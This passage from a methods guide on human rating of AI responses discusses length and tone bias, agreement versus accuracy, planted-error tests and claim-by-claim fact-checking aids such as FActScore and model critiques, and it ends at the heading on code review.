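A rater who uses surface signs isn't necessarily making a mistake. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that longer responses often contain more information. In its tests, making responses more detailed helped them win more often. Pasting the same response three times, or filling it with broad and unrelated details, made it lose more often, which suggests that the judge didn't simply prefer more words. That judge was GPT-4, not a person, and in one of the paper's examples it picked a long answer where people picked a concise one.

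Hosking and colleagues found 11 factual errors in 59 complex responses and 15 in 60 simple ones. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so it is weak evidence that raters could reasonably trust technical language a little more.

A confident tone might also reflect real knowledge. This can't be tested with the hidden instructions, because they imposed a tone regardless of what the model knew. Steyvers and colleagues measured each model's internal confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer, and selected the judgements in which the wording matched that confidence. In those judgements, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using data from the earlier experiment, and matching the wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. But it shows that tone can help raters when it reflects what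 the model knows.

How much a rater gains from judging responses by their tone depends on the responses in the project. Suppose careful readers verify 200 responses and find errors in 10 of 100 confident ones and 30 of 100 hesitant ones. A rater who marks every hesitant response as wrong, without checking anything, catches 30 of the 40 errors and wrongly flags 70 of the 160 correct responses. That gives a d-prime of about 0.8, not far below the best result in the critical-thinking test. If the two groups had 20 errors each, the same rater would catch half of the errors, flag half of the correct responses and have a d-prime of zero.

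A manager can run this count on a sample of the project's own responses, and should repeat it when the model changes. Training on preference labels may make a model more assertive, and raters could then learn little from its tone.

Raters can also have good reasons to prefer a response for its style. A numbered list is easier to follow than a paragraph when someone is assembling furniture, and that counts when raters judge which response is better overall. Layout is a problem only when it changes their answers about whether the instructions are correct.

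### A test that keeps the claims fixed

Most of the studies above changed the content along with the style. A project can avoid this by rewriting finished responses to change only one feature and keep every claim the same.

Someone lists every checkable claim in a response. An editor or a model then rewrites the response, and a second person who hasn't seen the original lists the claims in the new version. If the lists differ, the editor corrects the rewrite or drops it. This check matters most when a model does the rewriting. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 sometimes left out errors they had asked it to include, so they reviewed every answer by hand.

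| Feature | One version | Other version | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "As far as I know" | "Without question" | Extra claims, such as "historians agree" |
| Structure | Plain paragraphs | Headings and bullet points | Headings that add a claim or reveal the error |
| Length | Original wording | Added restatements and linking phrases | New facts, which would make it a different response |
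| Citations | No links | Links to real pages that don't support the claims | Pages that happen to reveal the error |

The rest of the design is a standard planted-error test. Half of the responses contain an error. Each rater sees only one version of a response and judges whether it contains a factual error.

For tone, the Suez response could have these two versions of the sentence with the false date, with similar wording in the rest of the response:

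> As far as I know, Britain got a say in 1882, when it bought the shares of Egypt's ruler, Ismail Pasha.

> Without question, Britain got a say in 1882, when it bought the shares of Egypt's ruler, Ismail Pasha.

Two more versions give the correct date, 1875. A hedged claim is arguably weaker than a firm one, so a rater could fairly judge the first sentence less harshly. Asking whether there is a factual error mostly avoids this problem, because 1882 is wrong whether the claim is hedged or firm.

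Suppose the manager prepares 100 responses in these four versions and has two raters judge each version. That makes 800 judgements, or 200 for each combination of tone and correctness. The invented results look like this:

| Tone | Responses with an error marked wrong | Correct responses marked wrong | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As far as I know" | 90 of 200 (45%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.7 |
| "Without question" | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.8 |

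The confident tone raised the miss rate from 55% to 70%. If the judgements are independent, the margin of error on that 15-point rise is about 9 points either way, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The confident tone made raters more reluctant to report errors but hardly changed their ability to tell right from wrong, as measured by d-prime.

If raters had caught the same share of errors in both tones, whether 80% or 30%, the manager could conclude that tone had little influence on them. But a 30% rate would mean that something else, such as a lack of time, was causing them to miss errors, so the manager has to check the miss rate as well as the difference between versions.

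It is better to test preference by pairing each version with the same third response and comparing how often each wins. If raters see the two versions side by side, they can only choose on style, because the facts are identical. Suppose the plain version wins 50% of the time and the version with bullet points wins 62%. Some of that gain may be deserved, because the second version is easier to use. But if raters also call it more truthful, the formatting is influencing their judgement of accuracy, because both versions state the same facts.

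A manager who tests structure may also find that it increases checking. The date in "1882: Britain buys Egypt's shares" is much easier to see on its own line than in the middle of a paragraph, so a rater who is willing to look things up might be more likely to check it.

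## Testing whether agreement and accuracy fall as responses get longer

A manager can also use a project's ordinary labels to check whether raters do worse on longer pairs. The manager groups the pairs by length, then compares the groups on agreement (how often two raters give the same judgement) and accuracy (how often a rater's judgement matches a verified answer). Many projects compute only agreement because it needs no verified answers, but raters who all like a confident tone can agree and still be wrong.

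### Grouping the pairs

The manager needs the raw labels to run this test. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which raters disagreed too much, and Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, dropped answers that two people had scored more than one point apart on a five-point scale. Both rules make sense for a training set, but if raters disagree more about long responses, the rules remove the evidence of it.

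The manager counts the words in both responses and divides the pairs by total length into three or four groups of about equal size, choosing the method before looking at any results. Recording the difference in length between the two responses also helps. A 1,000-word pair may have two 500-word responses, or one of 900 words and one of 100, and a rater who just picks the longer response will find the uneven pair much easier.

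Agreement in each group needs a correction for chance, because raters who use one label most of the time will often match by accident. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose raters judge which response is more truthful. On short pairs, they choose a tie 40% of the time and each response 30% of the time, so two raters would match by chance on 34% of pairs. On long pairs, they choose a tie 90% of the time and each response 5% of the time, so they would match by chance on 81.5%. If observed agreement is 60% on short pairs and 86% on long ones, kappa falls from 0.39 to 0.24 even though raw agreement rises by 26 points.

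*Frankentext* (2025) reports raw agreement rates of 0.67 to 0.97 among raters of AI-written stories, and warns that chance-corrected agreement can be low despite rates like these when most labels are the same. Kappa can therefore be low even when the raters are good, so it is worth reporting raw agreement and the share of each label alongside kappa.

Son and colleagues report that two people's scores were identical or one point apart in 83.85% of cases, but two people scoring at random on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time.

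The manager must also decide how to score a pair when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a response. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts compared long research reports written by AI systems. They agreed on 55.0% of pairs when such cases counted as disagreements, and on 82.9% under a looser rule. The paper describes the looser rule as half credit, but half credit for every disagreement would only raise 55.0% to 77.5%, so the rule must have given more credit than that. If it gave these cases full credit, the experts picked opposite reports in about 17% of pairs. Two projects with identical labels could therefore publish agreement figures about 28 points apart.

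### Getting verified answers

To measure accuracy, someone has to establish the right answer for a random sample of pairs from each length group. With 200 verified pairs per group and one label for each, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points.

The verified answers can be wrong too. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) studied cases where crowdworkers disagreed with official judgements about whether documents were relevant to a topic, and found that the official assessor was wrong in many of them.

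If the verified answers are wrong more often for long pairs, they could create a false length effect. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time at every length, and the verified answers are wrong for 5% of short pairs and 20% of long ones. If the raters' mistakes are unrelated to those in the verified answers, measured accuracy is 77% on short pairs and 68% on long ones. The people who verify long pairs therefore need enough extra time to check them as thoroughly as short ones.

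Some questions have no answer that can be looked up. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which gave every pair an expected winner. When practising lawyers compared the answers, their choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time. With this method, the manager has to trust that the prompts produced the intended difference in quality.

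### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose one response in a pair has a decisive error, one so serious that the other response is better regardless of style. A rater finds the error with probability q and then picks the better response. A rater who misses the error picks the flawed response with probability s, perhaps because it is longer or sounds more confident.

A rater can make the right choice by finding the error, or by missing it and happening to prefer the other response. The chance of a correct choice is therefore

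p = q + (1 − q)(1 − s)

If two raters work independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With q = 0.8 and s = 0.7, p is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.86. Agreement is 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76. The table compares these raters with two other invented groups. In all three groups, the flawed response is equally likely to be Response A or Response B, so chance agreement is 50%.

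| Invented raters | q | s | Accuracy | Agreement | Kappa | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most find the error | 0.8 | 0.7 | 86% | 76% | 0.52 | 95% |
| Few find it | 0.2 | 0.7 | 44% | 51% | 0.01 | 41% |
| Nobody finds it | 0 | 0.9 | 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 3% |

The raters who never find the error agree more often than the careful ones. An agreement rate of 82% is equally consistent with an accuracy of 90% or 10%, and the manager can't tell which it is from the agreement rate alone. Kappa doesn't help, because it corrects for random choices, and raters who all prefer the tidier response aren't choosing at random. Yang and colleagues make the general point that raters can agree because they rely on the same surface cues.

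When nobody finds the error, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. A majority of three is right 3% of the time, compared with 10% for a single rater. Five raters who miss the error would be unanimous on 59% of pairs, compared with 47% for five careful raters.

Raters can agree on a response because they all missed the same error, so unanimity doesn't always mean an item is easy. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each AI response and were unanimous on about a quarter of them. An AI judge matched the human verdict better when more of the people agreed, and the paper concludes that disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty. That is reasonable for responses that split the raters, but a response with an error that everyone missed would look like one of the easiest in the dataset.

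In the model, longer responses could also lower accuracy while raising agreement. In the earlier time-budget example, a rater with 15 minutes could check 18% of the claims when each response had 500 words and 5% when each had 1,000. If q equals those shares and s stays at 0.7, doubling the length lowers accuracy from 43% to 34% and raises agreement from 51% to 55%. A manager who tracked only agreement would conclude that raters were doing slightly better on long pairs.

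### Estimating q and s

A manager can estimate both values by showing some raters a pair that contains the error and others the same pair with the error corrected. A rater who misses the error presumably judges the response as if it had none. If 70% of raters prefer the corrected response to the other response in the pair, s is about 0.7. If 56% prefer the flawed version to that same response, then (1 − q) × 0.7 = 0.56, so q is about 0.2.

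The value of s varies from pair to pair and can be low. When the flawed response is short and plain, raters who check nothing will usually pick the other one and be right. Suppose raters never find errors and pick the longer response 90% of the time. If the longer response is the flawed one in half of the pairs, accuracy is 50% overall and agreement is 82%. Splitting the pairs by which response is longer would reveal the preference for length, because accuracy is 90% when the longer response is correct and 10% when it is not.

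The model assumes that raters miss errors independently, but they may search for the same phrase and misread the same page, as the third Suez rater did. This would raise agreement without improving accuracy.

Studies of people marking errors suggest that missed errors cause much of the disagreement. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), annotators found 418 errors in 21 computer-written stories, about 20 per story. They disagreed most often because one annotator had not marked something that the majority had marked as an error. When the researchers checked these cases, the majority was usually right.

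*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) recommends that, for rare kinds of error, researchers assume that annotators miss many errors but are usually right about the ones they report. On that view, an error reported by only one annotator deserves a second look before researchers discard it as an outlier.

The same paper explains that its annotators could agree closely on rare errors, such as bad maths, even after a correction for chance, because most of the text contained no such error and they agreed about that. When the researchers counted only words that at least one annotator had marked, they found that a second annotator had often not marked them. A longer response with one error has more error-free text for raters to agree about, so word-by-word agreement could look better simply because the response is longer.

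### Closeness in quality

Long and short pairs differ in more than length. If a project's long pairs mostly come from two strong models answering similar prompts, raters may disagree about them because the responses are similar in quality.

Hwang and colleagues found signs of this in their research reports. They had collected judgements of six systems, and recalculated agreement for smaller sets.

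| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| Three with high, middle and low rankings | 64.1% |
| The highest- and lowest-ranked | 73.1% |

Agreement was 18 points higher for the most different pair of systems than for the two best. The researchers concluded that people should interpret agreement in light of which systems the raters compared. Part of the difference results from the ranking method, because the ranking came from the experts' own preferences, and a system can finish far above another only if experts tend to agree about the two. Similar quality is still a plausible reason for much of the low agreement, but the study didn't compare reports of different lengths, so it can't show how much length contributed.

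Repeated ratings by the same person may show the same pattern. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged a pair again after three days, they again preferred 34 of the 46 responses they had first called "much better" and 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better". The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Accuracy could be lower on long pairs because more of them are close in quality, even if length itself has no effect. Suppose raters are right on 90% of pairs with a clear winner and 60% of close pairs, regardless of length. If 80% of short pairs have a clear winner, accuracy on short pairs is 84%. If only 40% of long pairs do, accuracy on long pairs is 72%. Shortening the long responses wouldn't reduce this 12-point gap if the pairs stayed equally close.

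The manager therefore needs a measure of how close two responses are in quality that doesn't come from the labels being tested. If raters skimmed a long pair and split evenly, their labels would make the responses look equally good even when one had a serious error. A separate panel with plenty of time could rate the difference in quality, or the manager could count the serious errors that the verifiers found in each response.

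### Controlling for the other differences

Topic can confound the effect of length. People probably ask for longer responses on harder subjects, and a rater who knows no tax law will struggle with even a short answer about it. Comparing short and long response pairs within the same topic removes some of this confounding.

**Claims.** Counting the claims in each pair helps explain which kind of length matters, but claims are also one of the main ways length adds work, so the manager should run the analysis with and without the count. If length seems to matter only when the analysis leaves out the count, trimming the wording of responses won't help raters much, but giving them fewer claims to check might.

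A rater who runs out of time on a long pair may choose a tie. Dropping ties before computing accuracy then removes the pairs on which raters gave up. It is safer to count a tie as wrong when the verified answer has a clear winner, and to report the share of ties in each length group.

Some raters may skip long pairs, leaving them to others. Son and colleagues found that large disagreements often involved raters who gave identical scores to several responses very quickly, or who spent more than 1,000 seconds on one. If a few such raters judged most of the long pairs, their habits would look like an effect of length.

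With enough labels, a logistic regression can adjust for all of these together. It predicts the log-odds that a label is correct:

log-odds = a + b × log₂(total words) + c × quality gap + d × claims + topic effect + rater effect

The coefficient b is the change in the log-odds each time the length doubles. If b is −0.3, a rater who is right 80% of the time on 500-word pairs would be right about 75% of the time on otherwise similar 1,000-word pairs. The manager can run the same regression on whether two raters agreed. A term that allows a curve is also worth adding, because people in the critical-thinking test by Friedman and colleagues did best with medium-length answers.

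A regression can adjust only for measured differences. Randomly assigning raters to short or long versions of the same pairs, as in the planted-error tests, is more reliable. Both responses in a pair should grow by the same amount, so that the gap in length doesn't favour either.

The manager can learn more by lengthening some responses with restatements and others with verified extra facts. Restatements add words but almost no claims to check, while extra facts add both. If accuracy falls only with the extra facts, the added checking is causing the drop. If it falls equally with restatements, the added reading is enough to cause it.

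### What studies have found

Very few studies isolate the effect of length. None of those below had people judge the same pair of AI responses at several lengths, with the gap in quality held constant, and measured both agreement and accuracy. They also cover different kinds of work, and their results are mixed.

The clearest drop in agreement comes from translation. *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (2020) grouped English–German translations by the length of the original text and found that annotators agreed less on longer ones. It suggests heavier mental load as a possible cause and cites three earlier studies with similar results. Translation segments are usually about a sentence long, so even the longest are much shorter than a typical chat response. Longer sentences may also be harder to translate well, and the comparison doesn't separate that from the difficulty of judging them. *Calpric*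 (2020) doesn't isolate the difficulty of judging longer text either. People agreed less when they labeled whole privacy policies than when they labeled short extracts, partly because they chose different places to begin and end a label.

Chandar, Webber and Carterette (2013), in *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement*, tested whether several features of news articles, including length, predicted disagreement among three people who had judged the articles' relevance to each of 48 topics. They expected longer articles to cause more disagreement. The relationship went in that direction but narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.052), and they concluded that any effect of length was too weak for their experiment to detect.

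The evidence was clearer for entropy, which is high when an article spreads its words over a wide vocabulary. Articles with high entropy drew more disagreement (p < 0.001), which the researchers read as a sign that people disagree more about articles with no single focus. But they found entropy only weakly useful as a predictor, and it was only slightly better than length at ranking articles by how likely people were to disagree about them. Longer articles also tend to use more different words, and the researchers tested each feature separately, so some of the entropy result could be an effect of length. If focus is what matters, a long response that sticks to one point may be easier to judge than a shorter one that wanders.

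They also found less disagreement about difficult writing, though they had expected more. Many of the easy-to-read articles that divided people were transcripts of speeches, debates and interviews, which have short sentences but ramble. A rating project that used a readability score to predict which pairs need extra raters could therefore pick the wrong pairs.

In *DeepRepoQA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026) had three experts and three AI models all score the same 360 answers to questions about software code. The correlation between the two panels' average scores was 0.983 for answers under 100 words, 0.985 for those of 100 to 300 words, and 0.919 for longer ones.

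This drop is small, and it doesn't measure agreement between raters, because averaging hides disagreement within each panel. Two of the experts' scores had a rank correlation of 0.917, but the third expert's scores had correlations of only 0.680 and 0.668 with theirs. The researchers don't report agreement between experts by length, so the experts could have agreed less on long answers, or more.

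The drop could also come from the answers rather than the judges. A correlation falls when the answers being scored are more alike in quality, even if the judges are just as careful. If both panels' random errors stayed the same size, halving the spread of quality among the longest answers would reduce a correlation of 0.98 to 0.92. The length groups probably did contain different kinds of answer. When the model answered without looking at the code, its answers averaged 87 tokens (words or pieces of words), so most of them were presumably in the shortest group.

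In the study by de Langis and colleagues, pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. The researchers took this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality, which may be true for the short texts they used. But they compared raters with each other, not with verified answers, and in the q and s model, raters who all skip the error can agree very well.

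In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short AI-written hotel highlights, such as a promise of river views, by comparing them with the hotel's full description. Two people marked each highlight. The researchers measured how much the two sets of marks overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1, and reported "longer" and "shorter" groups separately. The figures at first seem to show raters doing better with longer texts.

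| What counts as a match | Longer group | Shorter group |
|---|---|---|
| Marks overlap | 0.340 | 0.284 |
| Marks overlap and name the same kind of error | 0.199 | 0.106 |

The labels refer to the hotel descriptions, which the researchers split by length to give workers realistic time estimates. The AI-written highlights were brief in both groups, so the comparison shows what happens when workers have more source text to check against. This is similar to a rater having to find one fact on a long web page.

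Workers' marks overlapped more when the descriptions were longer, but they seem to have been less accurate. Company experts checked 60 marks and found that 32 pointed to no real error, with more of these false marks in the group with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error. If so, two workers looking for the same hard-to-find fact would often make the same mistake, which would raise the overlap. The overlap scores also aren't corrected for chance, and only 24% of workers passed the attention checks, so the difference between the groups may have other causes.

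## Reducing what each rater must read and verify

A manager whose raters do worse on long pairs can give them more time, but checking all 50 claims in a 1,000-word pair costs about $23 per label. It may be cheaper to change the task so that each rater reads less or checks fewer claims. Some of these changes cost almost nothing, while others need more people or another model.

### Shorter responses and separate jobs

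The easiest change is to ask the models for shorter responses. In the time-budget example, a rater with 15 minutes could check 18% of the claims when each response had 500 words and 44% when each had 250. This works if the project doesn't need judgements of long responses. If people will use the finished model to write long reports, raters have to judge long reports, because labels on short answers can't show which long ones are accurate.

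Showing raters one response at a time is just as easy to set up, but it doesn't save time. They still read 1,000 words for two responses, and making two decisions instead of one leaves them time for eight checks instead of nine. They don't have to remember one response while reading the other, but they also can't notice that the two give different dates. As a compromise, raters can compare the two responses only when their scores are equal, as the *Cheems* raters did.

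A project can also assign fact-checking and preference rating to different people. Suppose three raters spend 15 minutes each on a 1,000-word pair, and each checks nine of its 50 claims at random. If one claim is false, each rater has an 18% chance of checking it. The chance that at least two of them check it is only about 9%, and a rater who finds the error alone may be outvoted.

The project could divide the same 45 minutes differently. Three raters each take about five minutes to read the pair and choose a response. That leaves 29 minutes for a fourth person to read the pair and check 25 claims before the raters start. This person has a 50% chance of checking the false claim, and if they find the error, all three raters know about it when they choose. The raters can still decide that the error is minor.

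However, a mistake by the checker now affects every rater. If the checker confuses the purchase of the canal shares with the occupation of Egypt, as the third Suez rater did, three raters will trust a false date. Having a second person check the most important claims would reduce this risk.

### Judging one clause at a time

Raters can also judge a long text in small pieces. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this on summaries in *LONGEVAL*, asking raters whether the source document supported what the summary stated.

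They began by surveying 162 papers that had tested systems on summaries averaging at least 150 words. In 73% of the papers, nobody judged the long summaries. Of the 44 papers with human judgements, 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole, and only six had them judge smaller pieces. Although 33 of the 44 used several raters per summary, only 12 reported how much the raters agreed. Twenty papers mentioned that human evaluation of long summaries was slow, difficult or expensive, mainly because the texts were long.

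Krishna and colleagues then compared the two methods on 120 summaries from two datasets. SQuALITY's summaries average 227 words and cover English science fiction stories of about 5,200 words. PubMed's summaries average 205 words and cover biomedical articles of about 3,100 words. People wrote some of the summaries and models wrote the rest.

For the first method, three raters scored each summary as a whole, on a scale of 1 to 100 for the stories and a five-point scale for the articles. For the second, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks, which mostly produced single clauses. Three raters marked each piece as supported or unsupported, and a summary's score was the share of supported pieces. The table shows how much the raters' scores for the same summary varied, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

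| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The models copied heavily from the articles, so for half of their summaries the researchers blocked them from copying any run of six words. The third row covers those summaries, where judging clauses had the smallest advantage.

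Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but the clause method gave more precise estimates from the same number of summaries.

Part of the improvement comes from averaging. One mistake among 20 clauses moves the score by five points, while a score for a whole summary depends on a single impression and on how generous the rater is. But the two methods also used different raters. Those who judged clauses had scored at least 85% on a test in which half of the clauses contained planted errors, while those who scored whole summaries came from other projects. Some of the difference could therefore be due to better raters.

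The smaller spread also doesn't show that the clause scores were more accurate.

Judging a response clause by clause doesn't make up for unsuitable raters. Krishna and colleagues first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had the site's "Master's" qualification and approval ratings above 90%. These workers got 62% right on the planted-error test, where guessing gives 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90%.

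### Judging only some of the clauses

Judging every clause of a long text takes a lot of work, so Krishna and colleagues also tested what happens when each rater judges a random share of the clauses. They did this by drawing random subsets of the judgements they had already collected.

Scores based on half of the clauses ranked summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 means identical rankings). At these values, the partial and full scores put two summaries in the same order about nine times in ten. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because the full scores include the judgements used for the partial scores.

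The spread between raters was 30% to 40% wider when they judged half the clauses than when they judged all of them. For the biomedical summaries, raters who judged 30% of the clauses or fewer disagreed more than raters who scored whole summaries. Giving each rater a different random set of clauses worked better than giving every rater the same set, which makes sense because three raters with different sets cover more of the text.

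Judging half of the clauses in a summary probably saves less than half of the time, because raters speed up as they get to know the source document. They took a median of 116 seconds per clause on the first five clauses but 41 seconds over all clauses. A rater who checks only five claims in each text does not reach the faster pace.

The researchers also tried to help raters find the right passage. They planted errors in 50 clauses, left 50 others unchanged, and highlighted sentences in the source story that a program had matched to each clause. Accuracy was 92% with these highlights and 93% without, and raters took slightly longer with them (48 seconds against 41). Highlights the researchers chose by hand didn't improve accuracy either, but they did speed up the first five clauses, to 60 seconds each.

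Nearly all of the five raters who answered a questionnaire afterwards said they had to read the whole document first. This is understandable because a highlighted sentence can confirm a clause, but a rater who suspects that nothing in the document supports the clause has to check the rest of the text. Highlights may therefore help least with false claims, which matter most in a rating project.

### Checking claim by claim

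A response from a chat system usually has no single source document, so raters have to find their own evidence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed a method for this and tried it on biographies. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. One group of raters divided each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, by correcting a list that a model had drafted. Other raters then looked for each fact in the English Wikipedia and marked it supported, unsupported or irrelevant. The score is

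FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts

Sentences were too large a unit to verify, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The sentence about the Suez Canal, "Ferdinand de Lesseps, a French diplomat, led the company that built it", contains at least four facts: he was French, he was a diplomat, he led a company, and that company built the canal.

At this level of detail, the biographies had 26 to 41 facts in 110 to 155 words, or about 24 per hundred words, twice the density estimated for the Suez response. Biographies are unusually dense, but a project that checks facts this finely should expect many more claims than the 50 in the time-budget example.

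The work cost $4 per biography. If the cost grew in proportion to length, a 1,000-word pair would cost about $29. When two raters checked the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system.

All three systems made more errors later in the biography. Min and colleagues suggest that well-known facts, such as nationality and profession, tend to come first, and that an early error can lead to others. The systems date from 2023, and newer ones may not show the same pattern. But if errors do gather near the end of a response, where raters pay the least attention, it is sensible to check the later claims more often.

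The researchers rechecked 30 facts that raters had marked unsupported in one system's biographies and found that the raters were wrong about three. Seven others had required reading a whole Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have included if true, such as an actor's role in a famous film. These take much longer to check than a wrong date.

### Letting a program split and check

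Dividing the text into claims is now relatively easy. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers reviewed 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the original, although 13 couldn't be understood without the surrounding text, for example because of an unexplained "he".

People also tend to agree on what the claims are. In *VISTA* (2025), raters' lists of the claims in the same conversation turns overlapped closely, with an average F1 of 0.86. The raters had all started from the same machine-made list, which must have raised the agreement.

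Min and colleagues also automated the checking with a program that looked up Wikipedia passages and a model that decided whether they supported each fact. The automated estimate of a system's average score was within 2% of the human one. Individual verdicts may be less accurate than that, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The researchers used the method on 6,500 responses from 13 systems, which would have cost $26,000 with human raters.

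Wei and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to web searches. Their program, SAFE, splits a response into facts, rewrites each one to make sense alone, drops the irrelevant ones and searches the web for the rest. According to Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Wei and colleagues found that SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert human raters. Such raters often miss errors, so doing better than them is a fairly weak test.

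Automated checking also gets harder with length. *ElementCheck* (2026) notes that the number of items to check grows rapidly in long responses, and that more detailed checking takes more computing and time. It also cites two studies in which the way a text was split affected the verdicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring mistake in splitting, where several facts stay together in one claim and the checker accepts them all on partial evidence. If "in 1882, Britain bought the shares of Egypt's ruler, who was deep in debt" is a single claim, a checker could find evidence for the purchase and the debt but miss the error in the year.

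### What claim-by-claim checking loses

Checking each claim separately can give a misleading result even if every verdict is correct.

A response can score well on FActScore by leaving things out, because the score is the share of stated facts that are supported. A biography with three supported facts scores higher than one with 40 facts, two of them wrong. An answer about a drug could omit a dangerous interaction and still get a perfect score if everything it states is supported. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures only precision.

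The method also counts every fact equally, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. In Wang and colleagues' football example, a response that gets only the winner right scores one out of three, and a response that gets only the date and city right scores two out of three, although the first is better. A project can give important facts more weight, but someone then has to decide which ones are important.

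Some errors exist only between claims. Consider these two sentences:

> British troops occupied Egypt. The government then bought Ismail Pasha's shares in the canal.

Both events happened, but the purchase came seven years before the occupation. The error is in the word "then", which may be lost when the response is split into a list of separate facts. The same problem can affect causes, comparisons and conclusions, as when correct reasoning is followed by the opposite answer.

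The *VISTA* raters could verify some individual claims only by looking at earlier turns in the conversation. They also judged that many claims marked as verifiable in earlier datasets were unverifiable, which suggests that a form with only "true" and "false" leads raters to guess.

Someone still has to read the whole response to catch these problems. Claim checking therefore works best when someone also judges the response as a whole and can see the checker's results.

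### What a sample of claims can find

Most projects can't afford to check every claim. Suppose a response has 30 claims and a rater checks 10 of them at random. If three are false, the chance that the rater checks none of the false ones is

(20 ÷ 30) × (19 ÷ 29) × (18 ÷ 28) = 0.28

so the chance of checking at least one is 72%. If only one claim is false, the chance is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. The table gives the chance for other numbers.

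| False claims among 30 | 5 checked | 10 checked | 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 31% | 56% | 90% |
| 3 | 43% | 72% | 97% |
| 5 | 63% | 89% | over 99% |

These figures assume that a rater who checks a false claim always recognises it. If raters recognise 80%, the 33% falls to 27%.

Sampling works well when errors are common but poorly when they are rare. Krishna and colleagues warned that judging only part of a summary might miss problems in texts with very few errors, but thought this wasn't a concern for the systems of the time, which made many. It is a bigger concern with better models. If one claim in 30 is false, a rater who picks claims at random has to check 27 to have a 90% chance of including it.

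Whether checking a sample of claims is enough depends on what the project needs. A team that wants to know how often a model makes false claims can check 10 claims in each of 100 responses. If 5% of the 1,000 claims are false, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, or somewhat more because errors tend to cluster in the same responses. A team that needs a correct label for each response pair can't average out its mistakes, so a 33% chance of finding the decisive error isn't good enough.

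Three raters can cover all 30 claims if each takes a different 10. But only one rater will check each claim, so if a claim is false, a project that discards outlier labels would probably discard the only label that reflects the error. The raters should report errors separately from their labels, and someone should look at each report before combining the labels.

Raters can also flag claims that need a second look by saying when they are unsure. In *VeriTrail* (2025), raters who checked claims against news articles agreed less on the claims they had expressed doubt about, so asking raters about their doubts is an easy way to find difficult cases. To limit reading, *VeriTrail* gave raters only nine or ten articles per claim instead of the whole collection. This was enough for most claims, but 13% needed the full set, so preselecting the evidence would have made a correct verdict impossible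 for some of them.

### Showing raters a model's critique

Random sampling wastes checks on claims that are obviously fine. A model that reads the response first could point raters towards the doubtful ones.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this idea at OpenAI, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked raters to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of long passages. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had noted the hidden flaw. Raters worked either alone or with eight critiques from a model, each shown with the model's own score for its helpfulness. They could click on a critique to adopt it and then edit it. Raters had no time limit.

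| | Alone | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques helped, and raters didn't take much longer. But raters still missed more than half of the hidden flaws when they had eight critiques to read.

The share of valid reports hardly changed, but raters reported more flaws overall, so the number of invalid reports also rose. The published figures imply an increase from about 0.23 to 0.39 invalid reports per summary. Saunders and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, which a rating project would need.

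Raters also gave lower scores when they saw critiques, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6, and they found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, which may mean that most were well written or that raters didn't examine them closely.

### Code review with a critic

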